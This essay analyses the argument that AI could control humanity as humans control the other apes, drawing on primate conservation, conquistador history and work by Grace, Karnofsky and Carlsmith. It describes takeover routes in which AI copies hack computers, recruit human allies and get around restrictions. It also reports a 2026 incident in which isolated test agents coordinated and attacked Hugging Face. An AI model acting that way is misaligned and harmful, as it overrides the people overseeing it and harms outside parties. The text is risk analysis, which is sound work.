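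Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (2016), reply that the original paper had already covered learning from parents. If people copy the best performer only a fraction *p* of the time and their parents otherwise, the right-hand side of the equation is multiplied by *p*. This slows change but does not alter the group size at which gain turns into loss. The effect disappears only if nobody ever copies anyone better than their parents. They add that hunter-gatherers commonly learn from their parents first and from outstanding individuals later, as when Aka foragers in central Africa learn from great hunters.

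That answers the theoretical objection fairly well, but the evidence on group size is more mixed. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found that, among 40 farming and herding groups, larger populations had richer and more complex toolkits. Mark Collard later co-wrote the critique of Henrich, which also draws on other studies by Collard that found no such link elsewhere. Henrich and colleagues object that those studies counted each group's members when they should have counted everyone who exchanges information, which may be many more people if neighbouring groups are in contact.

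Experimental results are also mixed. Henrich and colleagues cite several experiments in which larger groups built up more skill. But in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, participants made paper planes after seeing those of one, two or four predecessors, and flight distance improved over the generations only for those who saw one. The larger groups produced some better planes, but seeing more planes may have overloaded people's memories. The same paper cites a review of the archaeology that disputes the Tasmanian decline, arguing that the Tasmanians lost simple bone tools but later made more complex stone tools, clothes and canoes.

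Henrich and colleagues left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper and wrote that "theoretically, little hinges on this single example." The example matters even less to the comparison with apes, because both sides accept that people inherit skills they couldn't have worked out alone. They disagree about how much a group's size determines the skills it can keep.

### Three hundred thousand years

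The oldest fossils that researchers generally assign to *Homo sapiens* are about 300,000 years old. Farming began around 12,000 years ago, so humans have farmed for only about 4 per cent of the species' existence. Industry began about 250 years ago. Human power over the rest of nature grew enormously over the last few thousand years, although human brains changed little.

Humans were an unusual ape long before farming. People had settled Tasmania more than 20,000 years before anyone farmed, and they survived the last ice age there, whereas wild chimpanzees have never left tropical Africa. A participant in the discussion *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* notes that early *Homo sapiens* already depended on cooking and grinding their food, which they had to learn from one another. The writer David Chapman, quoted in the same discussion, therefore goes too far when he concludes that for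 hundreds of thousands of years "humans were not more powerful than chimpanzees." But humans were not yet clearing forests for plantations, and a visitor 100,000 years ago would have had little reason to expect that the gorillas' future would depend on them.

Chimpanzees never built up a stock of knowledge comparable to ours, so something about human minds made ours possible. But anyone who argues that intelligence leads to control has to explain why farming and industry took so long to follow.

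### A genius in the Stone Age, and a machine on the internet

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, uses two imaginary people to separate individual intelligence from inherited knowledge. Alice is a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob is an average person in twenty-first-century America. Alice may struggle all day for a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Most of the intelligence behind Bob's power belonged to Alice and everyone who lived between them. Bob can also coordinate with others better, because he has banks and instant messages and Alice had at most an occasional gathering of several tribes.

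Grace concludes that a machine as clever as a human, with nothing else, would be in Alice's position. She also argues that a machine twice as clever as anyone alive wouldn't have technology twice as good as everyone else's, because each person adds almost nothing to the technology people share. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, even though the mathematician John von Neumann worked on it. So she doubts that one or a handful of systems somewhat cleverer than people would quickly outdo a whole society.

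The obvious reply is that AI systems, unlike Alice, start with training on a large part of what humans have written, far more than any person could read. Grace accepts this. Her best guess is that AI systems will easily beat humans at coordinating and at extracting information from the shared stock of knowledge, so they may be *better* placed if the cultural account is right than if individual intelligence is what matters. Some knowledge isn't written down. For example, a factory embodies the work of its designers, but its present owner may be unable to explain half of it. Grace expects machines to pick up this kind of knowledge too, if people give them the same opportunities that humans have.

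AI systems can also pass on what they learn in a way that people can't. A human expert takes 20 or 30 years to train, and each successor has to begin again. Someone who copies a trained AI gets a second expert in minutes, with everything the first had learned. In terms of Henrich's equation, α is zero for that transfer, and even a very small group of machines would lose nothing from one generation to the next. (Copies of one system may also try fewer different things than the same number of people would, which would reduce β.)

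The ability to copy AI systems also weakens the argument from the Manhattan Project. Grace grants that many AI systems could together be more capable than a large number of people. If a company can run 100,000 copies of a system as good as a research scientist, it has something much closer to a society than to a lone genius.

The size of this advantage depends on what separated humans from chimpanzees. One participant in the forum discussion argues that a species either accumulates knowledge or it doesn't. On this view, humans made that jump and other apes never did, so AI could accumulate knowledge faster than humans but could not repeat the jump. Another participant suspects that speed and scale alone could be enough. He imagines being awake only one day a month while everyone else carries on as usual, and thinks he would probably be overwhelmed within a few of those days. Neither offers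 evidence about machines, but the first argument shows that we can't simply assume AI would be as far ahead of humans as humans are of chimpanzees.

Grace's remaining point is that what a person can get out of a society depends heavily on their position in it, including whether anybody employs them, pays them or listens to them, and whether they are a citizen or the president. An AI system may have read everything and still have no bank account, no property and no right to sign a contract. If its owners sell its work, they keep the money, and its discoveries become shared knowledge that everyone else can use too. Under those conditions, it could do a lot of brilliant work and gain hardly any power from it.

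Apes never had this leverage over humans, because early humans got nothing from chimpanzees that the chimpanzees could have withheld. AI systems depend on human knowledge, and they get most of its benefits through jobs, accounts and permissions that people control. That control is a real advantage for humanity, but only as long as people use it. Much of the written record has already gone into training, and people have commercial reasons to grant the jobs, accounts and permissions too, since an assistant that can spend money and sign for deliveries is more useful than one that can't. Grace herself expects that systems that keep growing more powerful might take power in the long run if nothing else about their situation changes.

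### How the apes came to harm

*Impending extinction crisis of the world's primates* (Alejandro Estrada and colleagues, 2017) reviewed the 504 primate species then recognised. About 60 per cent were threatened with extinction and about 75 per cent had declining populations. Farming threatened 76 per cent of the species, logging and wood-cutting 60 per cent, hunting and trapping 60 per cent, and livestock ranching 31 per cent. These figures overlap because most species face several threats. The great apes were worse off than the average primate. By the end of 2017, the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) classed both gorilla species and all three orangutan species as critically endangered on its Red List of threatened species, and chimpanzees and bonobos as endangered.

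These threats make one another worse. Farmers clear forest for crops or pasture, and the animals there lose their food and shelter or end up in patches too small to support them. Loggers may leave much of a forest standing, but the roads they build let hunters get in and carry meat out. Apes recover slowly because a female usually has a single infant every four years or more, so a village that shoots a few gorillas a year can wipe out a local population without anyone intending it.

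Hardly any of the harm to apes came from people who wanted there to be fewer of them. Hunters kill apes intentionally, but they do it for meat or money, and a farmer who plants oil palms where orangutans used to feed may never have seen one.

People can infect apes with disease even when they have come to help them. In *Pandemic human viruses cause decline of endangered great apes*, Sophie Köndgen and colleagues (2008) found two common human viruses in wild chimpanzees that had died in outbreaks of respiratory illness at a research site in Côte d'Ivoire. The viruses were closely related to strains then circulating among people worldwide. The chimpanzees had grown used to having researchers nearby, which exposed them to infection. Yet surveys also showed that the researchers' presence protected the chimpanzees by keeping poachers away.

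The mountain gorilla is the main exception to the decline. About 250 lived in the Virunga volcanoes of central Africa in 1981. Surveyors counted 604 there in 2015 and 2016, and a second population in Uganda brought the total above 1,000. In 2018, the IUCN moved the subspecies from critically endangered to endangered.

The recovery of the Virunga mountain gorillas took a lot of work. In *Extreme conservation leads to recovery of the Virunga mountain gorillas*, Martha Robbins and colleagues (2011) compared groups that had only conventional protection, such as anti-poaching patrols, with groups that were used to people. Rangers guarded the groups that were used to people every day, and vets removed snares and treated infections. Between 1967 and 2008, these groups grew by about 4 per cent a year, while those with only conventional protection shrank by about 0.7 per cent a year.

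### The goals inside the comparison

The gap in capability between humans and mountain gorillas has, if anything, widened since 1981, as people acquired the internet and satellite maps. The gorillas' prospects improved because some people wanted them to survive and others wanted income from gorilla tourism. Much else happened in the region over those years, including wars, so this isn't a clean experiment. But the number of gorillas more than doubled while the gap was growing, so the gap can't be what determines whether the weaker species declines.

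The gap in capability does explain why gorillas could neither stop the clearing of their forests nor arrange for their own protection. The recovered population still depends on what three governments decide. This supports the claim that a species can lose control of its future to a much more capable one. Whether it then declines or recovers depends on what the more capable species is trying to do.

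Humans harmed most primates by using up what the primates lived on. People wanted the land for crops and the trees for timber, and some wanted the animals for food. The harm required human aims that competed with the apes' need for the same land, but it did not require hostility. The respiratory infections are a partial exception because they required only that people be present, but they account for much less of the decline than farming does.

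The comparison with gorillas therefore includes a premise about goals. AI Impacts' version comes close to stating it, since its first step concerns what happens when humans and other animals *want* the same land. The fourth step, in which AI becomes the most capable "species", no longer mentions wants. The premise is easy to overlook because everybody knows what humans want, so nobody telling the gorilla story needs to argue for it.

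One could answer that the premise is easy to accept, because humans have thousands of different aims and a handful of them were enough to threaten most primates. Any species that acts on a large scale will probably want something its neighbours need. This is plausible for animals, which all have to feed themselves and raise young, and whose numbers tend to grow until something stops them. AI systems don't have that history. They use electricity, land and water, but at present this is because people decide to build and run data centres. Anyone who argues from the gorillas' fate to humanity's has to show that the machines, or the people who direct them, would pursue ends that use up what other people live on. Instrumental convergence, the claim that many different goals give reason to seek the same resources, is an attempt to show this for the machines.

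## Does the more capable party usually end up in control?

Humans' control over the other apes is a single case, so it can't show that superior ability generally brings control. Most other animal cases count against that rule, as does much of what we know about clever people. The best evidence for the rule comes from the early sixteenth century, when small Spanish and Portuguese forces overcame much larger states.

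### Chimpanzees and leopards

Elephants don't rule over beetles, and Grace doubts that they even have more control over their environment than gnats do. The second point is debatable, since elephants can turn woodland into grassland by knocking down trees. But elephants and insects hardly compete, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether the more capable party usually ends up in control.

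Chimpanzees and leopards are a better test because leopards eat chimpanzees. The opening post of *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* points out that chimpanzees are cleverer than the lions and leopards they live among, but fairly often die when they meet them. Chimpanzees haven't driven out the big cats or remade the forest to suit themselves. The post's writer, who claims no expertise, knows of no pattern in which the cleverest animal in an area controls it.

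The author's explanation is that a qualitative difference separates humans from all other animals, and a species on the human side of that threshold beats any species on the other side. On this view, differences that don't cross the threshold matter much less, which is why chimpanzees get so little from being cleverer than leopards.

Participants in the discussion disagree about what the threshold was. Several say it was the accumulation of knowledge over generations. One thinks it was the ability to make weapons better than other animals' natural ones, and that a bow and arrow would be enough. Another suggests it was shelter and food storage, which then led to weapons. It is hard to tell which of these mattered because only one species has crossed the threshold.

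On this view, the size of AI's lead over people matters less than whether there is a further threshold above the human level. A fairly small improvement might take a system past such a threshold, but if none exists, machines could be well ahead of people and gain little control from it. The author considers it an open question whether the threshold exists and has seen no reason to be, say, 90 per cent confident that it does.

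### Clever people, money and office

Comparing people of different intelligence provides many more cases. Grace reports that people with an IQ of 130, about the top 2 per cent, earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Elected representatives are only slightly cleverer than the public on average. Mensa, the high-IQ society, isn't very influential. Grace also observes that people who display their cleverness, such as writers and comedians, seem to get rich and famous more often than scientists and engineers, who use theirs to make decisions. That would be odd if intelligence were enormously useful for strategy, although she allows that it may only reflect which professions reward a few stars.

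A reader of Grace's essay objects that studies rarely measure IQs above 130, and that most of the very rich may be above that level. One could also object that humans are too alike for their differences to show what a very large gap would do. Grace answers this with Elo ratings, a numerical measure of chess skill. The best and worst human players are about 2,000 points apart, and an amateur is perhaps 400 to 2,800 points above someone who moves at random, based on guesses from a chess forum. So people differ a lot in at least one kind of strategic skill.

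These figures describe people who live under the same laws and can hire each other. A rich person of average intelligence can pay clever lawyers and accountants, so cleverness gives people little power over the rich. The figures are weaker evidence about a contest between groups that share no laws.

A small advantage could also build up over time, which a comparison at a single moment would miss. Grace imagines Charlotte, who is more intelligent, and David, who has more of everything else. Suppose Charlotte starts with 1 per cent of their combined resources. If her intelligence makes the ratio of her holdings to his grow by 5 per cent a year, she catches up after about 94 years. At 50 per cent a year, it takes about 11. But money and allies help people gain more money and allies, so David's lead may grow instead. Anyone who claims that the more intelligent party wins in the long run has to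 show that intelligence speeds up growth more than those other advantages do, and Grace knows of no reason to expect that.

### When commitment beats cleverness

A participant in *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* thinks that people who expect the cleverer side to win rely too much on games like chess and Go, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In many real conflicts, both sides can lose. In 1973, the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced a model of such conflicts, now called the Hawk–Dove game.

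Two animals want something worth V. A Hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt, and an injury lowers its payoff by C. A Dove makes a show of force but retreats if the other animal attacks. The table gives the payoff to the animal named on the left, with V = 4 and C = 10.

| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | (V − C)/2 = −3 | V = 4 |
| **Dove** | 0 | V/2 = 2 |

A lone Hawk does very well among Doves, but as Hawks become more common, they meet and injure each other more often. The two types do equally well when the proportion of Hawks is V/C, here 40 per cent, and the population settles there. This helps to explain why a stag often yields to a rival without a fight.

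The same payoffs describe the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each decides whether to swerve or drive straight, which is the equivalent of playing Hawk. If one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window where the other can see it, the other's best choice is to swerve, because 0 is better than −3. Superior reasoning doesn't help the second driver, since anyone who works out the payoffs correctly will swerve. During the Cold War, some people argued on similar grounds for automatic nuclear retaliation, since an enemy might doubt that a person would go through with it.

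Cleverness can be useless in a contest with fixed rules, such as a game of chicken in which the other driver has already thrown out the steering wheel. But a cleverer driver could throw out the wheel first or avoid the road altogether, so the example is less reassuring about an opponent that can choose which contests to enter.

### Small forces and large empires

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo makes the historical case that the more capable party usually ends up in control in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, a 2020 essay for AI Impacts. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He took the Aztec emperor hostage in his own palace and ruled through him. When the capital, Tenochtitlan, revolted, the Spaniards fought their way out with heavy losses. Cortés came back in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and at least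 80,000 native allies, and took the city.

Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He promised the emperor that he came in peace, ambushed him when they met, and then gave orders through him for months. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers around the Indian Ocean. According to Kokotajlo, by 1513 Albuquerque had carried out a plan to seize the ports that controlled the region's trade, sometimes fighting enemies who had more cannons than he did.

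Kokotajlo thinks that better technology explains part of this, but he doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training would have conquered Mexico. He attributes the rest to strategic and diplomatic cunning gained through experience. The Portuguese, for example, had been seizing African ports for more than a century. In his follow-up, *predictions questions about conquistadors*, he adds that Pizarro interviewed Cortés before setting out, whereas the Incas had never heard what happened to the Aztecs.

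That explanation makes the cases less similar to AI. The conquistadors had an advantage in knowledge, not intelligence. They knew things their opponents had no way of knowing, such as that an emperor could be captured at a meeting. AI systems and the people resisting them would both have access to accounts of Cortés, so those lessons wouldn't give AI the same advantage. Kokotajlo suggests that superior intelligence might do for an AI what experience did for the conquistadors, but the history doesn't test that.

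Matthew Barnett, replying to the essay, argued that disease was the main cause in the Americas. Smallpox reached the Incas before Pizarro did, killed the emperor and his heir, and set off the civil war that was under way when Pizarro arrived. By Barnett's figures, the disease killed between 60 and 90 per cent of the Incas within a few years. He also pointed out that Europeans did not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, because Africans had immunity to Old World diseases and Europeans had little protection against malaria.

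Kokotajlo replied that disease played no part in Albuquerque's success, and that even a tenth of the Inca empire would have vastly outnumbered Pizarro's men. Barnett argued that a state that loses 90 per cent of its people also loses its chain of command, so its strength falls by much more than 90 per cent. This seems right for the worst cases, but it fits Mexico less well, because Cortés had already captured the emperor before smallpox arrived, and the epidemic also killed many of his Tlaxcalan allies.

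To test his view, Kokotajlo wrote down predictions and then read a 1,400-page nineteenth-century history of the two conquests. He concluded that Cortés would have had more than a 10 per cent chance of winning without the disease, and possibly more than 50 per cent. He also came to think that horses mattered more than steel armour, and that the small ships the Spaniards built on the lake around Tenochtitlan may have been essential. Writing down the predictions first was good practice, but he checked them against a single old book and judged the results himself.

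Native allies are a more serious difficulty. Spaniards made up only about 1 per cent of the army that took Tenochtitlan. The archaeologist David Carballo, writing on Oxford University Press's blog, calls it a "blatant falsehood" that 500 Spaniards toppled the empire by superior technology, skill and courage. The people of Tlaxcala, who had resisted the Aztecs for decades, joined for their own reasons and supplied tens of thousands of experienced warriors, along with food and local knowledge. Mesoamerican states usually taxed defeated peoples but otherwise let them run their own affairs, so the Tlaxcalans didn't expect the direct rule Spain later imposed.

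The political scientist J. C. Sharman goes further in *Empires of the weak* (2019), arguing that Europeans had no general military superiority between about 1500 and the late eighteenth century. In his account, they expanded by deferring to strong Asian and African states, benefiting from disease in the Americas, and controlling seas that land-based powers didn't much care about. His earlier article, *Myths of military revolution*, notes that the gunpowder armies and tactics that supposedly explain European conquests were absent from the expeditions.

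The choice of cases also matters. Kokotajlo says he didn't cherry-pick, because the Aztecs and Incas had the two largest empires in the Americas. But a critic in *predictions questions about conquistadors* points out that the Spaniards did much worse against the Maya, who had no single ruler to capture, and that the Portuguese achieved little in Japan and even less in China.

If the Spaniards' Tlaxcalan allies did most of the fighting, the conquest of Mexico is poor evidence that a few people with better technology can defeat millions. It is still good evidence that a few people can end up ruling millions by joining an existing conflict. Kokotajlo makes the same point about AI, imagining a conflict in which people with AI advisers fight other people and the advisers end up in charge. An AI wouldn't need to defeat all of humanity if it could help one side win and then control that side.

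Even successful conquest doesn't always last. AI Impacts notes that powerful countries haven't generally wiped out weaker ones, and that most colonised countries eventually became independent. Unlike the mountain gorillas, colonised people could organise, learn from their rulers and take back control. Whether people could do the same under AI would depend on how large the gap in capability was.

### How much room is there above the human level?

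An AI can outperform humans only as far as the task allows. Grace calls the room for improvement above human performance "headroom", and it varies greatly from task to task.

Chess has a lot. The Elo system turns a lead of d rating points into an expected score, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as half:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

In chess, two players with equal Elo ratings each have an expected score of 0.5 per game. A player's expected score rises to 0.76 with a 200-point lead, 0.91 with 400 points and 0.99 with 800. Computers reached the world champion's level in 1997 and are now much stronger, so the best human players were far from the limit of chess skill.

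In noughts and crosses, extra skill stops helping once both players can play perfectly, which anyone can learn to do in an afternoon. Two perfect players always draw, so even the most intelligent machine imaginable would have an expected score of 0.5 against a person who had learned the game, the same as if they were equally capable.

Gaining control of a society involves some tasks that a machine could do far better than people and others where it may have little room to improve on them. Grace suspects that predicting human behaviour may resemble forecasting the weather, where small uncertainties grow until even a perfect forecaster can't see much further ahead. If so, a brilliant plan with many steps would go wrong about as often as a good one. In arithmetic, a machine could easily do far better than people, who can hold only a few digits in their heads. Grace expects much more room for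 improvement wherever humans use similarly clumsy methods.

In contests such as lawsuits, advertising and war, it is always possible to be better than the opponent. But if both sides improve, the gains may cancel out. Grace imagines trials in which the prosecutors and defence lawyers are all superb AI systems, and the verdicts are much the same as before.

This is also why she thinks the usual comparison between an AI and an unaided human is misleading. An AI that made pictures by itself would have been much faster than an artist in 2015, but hardly faster than an artist using an image generator in late 2022. The AI should be compared with people using the best tools available. Those people might keep up indefinitely, unless developers can't build the tools without also building systems that act for themselves, or people are too slow to compete.

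The Elo formula also assumes that both players start with the same pieces, so it can't be used to calculate how large a lead in skill would make up for starting without a queen. In a contest with AI, people would start with nearly everything of value, including the computers the AI runs on, and we have no equivalent of a chess rating for estimating how much ability the AI would need to overcome that advantage.

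### Hundreds of millions of copies

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argues in his 2022 Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI systems of roughly human ability could defeat humanity if there were enough of them.

Training a large AI model takes far more computation than running one copy of it. A company with enough computers to train the first human-level system could therefore use them afterwards to run many copies. Karnofsky estimated that it could run several hundred million for about a year each.

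A rough calculation shows where a figure of that size comes from. Suppose that training takes 10³⁰ operations and that one copy, thinking at human speed, needs 10¹⁴ operations a second. The same amount of computation as training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or roughly 300 million copies for a year. The result depends heavily on how many operations each copy needs, which nobody knows for a system that doesn't exist yet. If each needed 100 times as many, there would be 3 million copies.

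A more recent estimate gives a lower number of copies but also includes their speed. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, expects that the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of instances of it, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. A million instances would do as much thinking as 10 to 100 million people, although they might often have to wait for the physical world or slower software.

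Three hundred million copies of an AI system would be close in number to the population of the United States. Karnofsky argues that if they worked together against people, they could get money, break into computer systems and recruit human allies. With their allies' help, they could then set up a safe place to build more computers. No single copy would have to outwit anyone, and a few million copies might be enough.

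Karnofsky concludes that the systems could defeat humanity *if* something directed them towards that goal. Grace points out that the outcome also depends on how much of the systems' thinking would go into taking power, which she treats as an open empirical question. Whoever owned the computers would presumably run the copies to do useful work, so an estimate of the total number of copies is an upper limit on the number that might cooperate against people. The actual number would depend on what the copies were trying to do.

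### Intelligence and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor challenge the inference that greater ability leads to control. They argue that the important question is how much power AI systems have, and that intelligence is a poor guide to it. On their account, people became powerful mainly through technology, and AI is another technology that makes people more capable.

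Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI systems will become much more capable, and look for ways to keep this from giving the systems power. Many of their suggestions come from ordinary engineering and computer security. A company can give a program access only to the files it needs for its job, monitor what it does, and build in a cut-out that stops it if something goes wrong. None of this requires the people in charge to be cleverer than the program. They also expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, which would leave time to correct mistakes.

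This is a good reply to any argument that infers control directly from superior intelligence. Karnofsky's 300 million copies would achieve little if each could only read and write in one sealed folder. But the reply assumes that the restrictions work and that people will use them, even though a less restricted system is often more useful. Karnofsky's copies would get around them by breaking into computers and persuading people to help. The dispute therefore depends partly on how good AI systems are at hacking and persuasion, and on whether they can carry out long projects without supervision.

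### What AI systems could do in 2026

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it would take a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reports that GPT-4, a model from 2023, had a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person about 3.5 minutes. By May 2026, METR put the equivalent task length for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and considered its tests unreliable above 16 hours. A 50% success rate is enough for a lot of paid work, but would be poor for a secret plan that a single failure could expose.

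AI systems can already break into computer systems they were not given access to. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. That is far fewer than Karnofsky's number, but it shows that large groups of agents can cooperate without anyone arranging it.

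Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues later found, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. Giving to charity isn't clearly against the donor's interests, so the prediction may still be right, even though AI can now be more persuasive than trained people.

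## What does a capability argument prove on its own?

Even if AI systems became better than people at everything needed to take control of the world, including breaking into computers, winning people over and running long projects without supervision, it would still be an open question whether they would do so. We can test what follows from ability alone by imagining several systems that have the same abilities and differ only in what they are inclined to do.

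### Three systems with the same abilities

Imagine three AI systems, each with as many copies as Karnofsky estimated and each able to overpower humanity if it tried. The first is obedient. It does what its operators ask and stops when they tell it to. The second is indifferent to humans. It pursues its own project, such as proving theorems, without considering people's welfare. The third is opposed to humans and wants to remove them as an obstacle.

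All three systems could take control, but only the third would certainly try. The second might, if its project needed land and electricity that people were using. The first would try only if its operators ordered it to. An argument is valid if its conclusion can't be false when its premises are true. For the first system, the premise "AI could take control" is true and the conclusion "AI would take control" is false, so the premise doesn't entail the conclusion.

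AI Impacts' version of the second species argument avoids this problem by including the premise that humans will lose control if any "species" with superior cognitive abilities appears. The conclusion follows, but the obedient system is a counterexample to that premise. A defender could claim instead that more capable parties *usually* take control, but the history of animals, clever people and conquistadors gives only patchy support for this.

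A capability argument does show that people would depend on the system. With any of the three running, humanity keeps control only as long as the system, or whoever directs it, leaves humanity alone. Airline passengers depend on their pilot in a similar way. The pilot could kill all of them, so it makes sense to be careful about who gets to fly, but that ability alone gives passengers little reason to expect a crash.

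The extra premise may not need to be very strong. If developers build 20 such systems, and each independently has a 95 per cent chance of being obedient, the chance that all 20 are is only about 36 per cent. One disobedient system might be enough, unless the obedient ones could stop it. But the 95 per cent figure is a claim about what the systems are inclined to do, which nobody could work out by measuring their abilities.

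### Predicting the winner without the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the earliest writers on AI risk, compares predictions about AI with predictions about chess. Someone playing the best chess engine can be almost certain of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. Anyone who could predict the engine's every move could play just as well by making those moves themselves. He concludes that nobody could say exactly how a far more capable AI would defeat humanity, and that the lack of such an explanation is no reason to feel safe.

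This is a good answer to the demand for details, but the prediction about chess relies on the engine trying to win as well as on its strength. Suppose someone changes one line of the program so that it plays the move it rates worst. It can analyse positions as well as ever, but it will give away its queen and lose to a beginner. Someone who didn't know which version they were facing could predict very little about the result from the engine's rating. With AI, the dispute is usually about what the system is trying to do.

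Chess engines also have a long record of games played under fixed rules, while there is no record of contests between humanity and an AI. The comparison therefore doesn't support a forecast of defeat, but it supports one step in a mechanism-based argument fairly well. That step is that if an AI is trying to take control, and is much better than people at the skills this requires, our inability to see how it would succeed is no reason to think it would fail.

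### Dangers nobody has thought of

Any list of ways AI could cause a catastrophe is probably incomplete. The philosopher Leonard Dung points out that people who estimate the risk from particular scenarios will underestimate it if they miss an important one. A capability-based argument avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on any particular scenario. Similarly, a dam's hazard rating still applies if the dam fails because of a crack that no engineer has found.

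But nobody can say how likely the unlisted dangers are. Dung points out that one can always add "everything else" to a list of ways of surviving, but can't estimate its probability without some idea of what is in it. The same is true of unknown ways of dying. There may also be safeguards that nobody has thought of, so the incompleteness of the list is a reason to be less certain of either danger or safety.

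### Caution without a probability

Even the precautionary principle, the best-known rule for guarding against catastrophe, requires some likelihood of harm. Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, describes it roughly as a rule against choosing policies with a suitable likelihood of a very serious harm. If the bare possibility of catastrophe were enough, the principle would forbid almost everything, since somebody can imagine a disaster that starts from nearly any new technology.

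Vredenburgh also argues that the rule gives different results depending on which choices people judge together. Suppose that each of 1,000 decisions to build or release a slightly better AI system adds a 0.01 per cent chance of catastrophe. Someone who considers one decision at a time will find a tiny risk and a real benefit, and go ahead every time. Someone who considers all 1,000 together will find a risk of about 9.5 per cent. The rule doesn't settle which of them is right, and Vredenburgh is pessimistic, given the response to climate change, that politicians will take the longer view.

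Vredenburgh was commenting on a paper by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who replied that a careful decision-maker would count how this year's choices affect later ones. Each year of development builds AI deeper into society and makes it harder to give up, so a year that does little harm can still raise future risk. This is sensible, but it requires estimating how the risk grows, which is hard without some account of where the harm comes from.

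Minor precautions need much less support than drastic ones. A high hazard rating is enough reason for engineers to examine a dam for ways it could fail, and great capability alone could justify similar scrutiny of an AI system. A worldwide ban would be far more disruptive, and it is hard to defend without at least a rough idea of how likely harm is.

### The comparison with corporations

Grace tests the case for AI risk by rewriting it to be about corporations. A corporation pursues goals, such as revenue, that differ from what people in general want. Nobody knows how to give it exactly the right goals. It can do far more than any individual, which gives it better access to money and influence. By the same reasoning, corporations should end up taking the future from humans. Grace accepts that the argument points to real problems with corporations, but she concludes that it proves too much,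 because people don't generally think corporations will end humanity.

Grace's objection applies to more than arguments from capability, since the case she rewrote includes premises about goals. But it is harder to answer with an argument from capability alone, because corporations already have abilities that no individual has. Airbus builds airliners, which nobody could do alone. Someone who argues only from superior ability has few ways to explain why AI would be dangerous when Airbus isn't.

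Grace considers three explanations: corporations consist of humans who can rein them in, they aren't smart enough, and they aren't coherent enough. She answers that the original argument must then mention them. The first seems the strongest. A corporation can do only what it can get people to do, and its staff can refuse, resign or go to the police, whereas a system that runs on computers doesn't need anyone's cooperation at each step. But this is a difference in how the two are built, so someone who uses it has started to describe a mechanism.

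The explanation that corporations aren't smart enough still relies only on capability. A company combines many people's knowledge, but nobody in it thinks better or faster than a person can, so it may fall below the level at which superior ability becomes dangerous. This saves the argument by assuming that danger begins at a higher level of capability, which nobody has specified.

An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, replies that Grace chose the wrong organisations. It argues that we should expect the largest risks to come from the most powerful organisations, and that the governments of the United States and China are much more powerful than any company. This is a fair correction, since some governments have nuclear weapons and no company does. But ability alone doesn't make a government dangerous. France could overrun Luxembourg in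 a day if nobody else stepped in, and Luxembourg is safe mainly because France doesn't want to.

### No test and no remedy

Suppose a company has two equally capable AI systems. Its engineers trained one carefully and gave it access only to the files it needs, while they trained the other in a hurry and gave it access to the company's whole network. Someone who argues only from capability has to call the two systems equally dangerous.

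It follows that no test could show a highly capable system to be safe. Developers can measure what a system can do, but only a low score would be reassuring, because a high score would always count as evidence of danger. They could remove the danger only by making the system less capable or not building it.

An argument from mechanism can be more useful than an argument from capability alone. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) breaks the familiar argument about misaligned goals into five steps, including rapid self-improvement and resistance to correction. Most of these steps suggest something to work on. For example, researchers could test whether a system resists being switched off.

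The extra detail makes the argument more likely to be wrong somewhere, because each step might be false, and the claims together can't be more probable than the least probable one. A step the argument doesn't need therefore weakens it for no benefit. Rapid self-improvement may be such a step, since several decades of ordinary research might also produce a system too capable to stop.

### Six stages and about 5 per cent

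Carlsmith's 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, concerns AI systems that are highly capable, make and carry out plans, and understand their strategic position. Carlsmith divided the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six stages and estimated the probability of each, assuming all the earlier ones had happened.

| Stage | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
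| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power in such ways and cause enormous damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
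| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Written out, the calculation is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Most of the report's assumptions about the systems' aims are in the third and fourth stages. Leaving them out would raise the product to about 20 per cent, because omitting a stage amounts to treating it as certain, but the catastrophe would be no more likely. A short argument from capability can seem more probable than a detailed one for the same reason.

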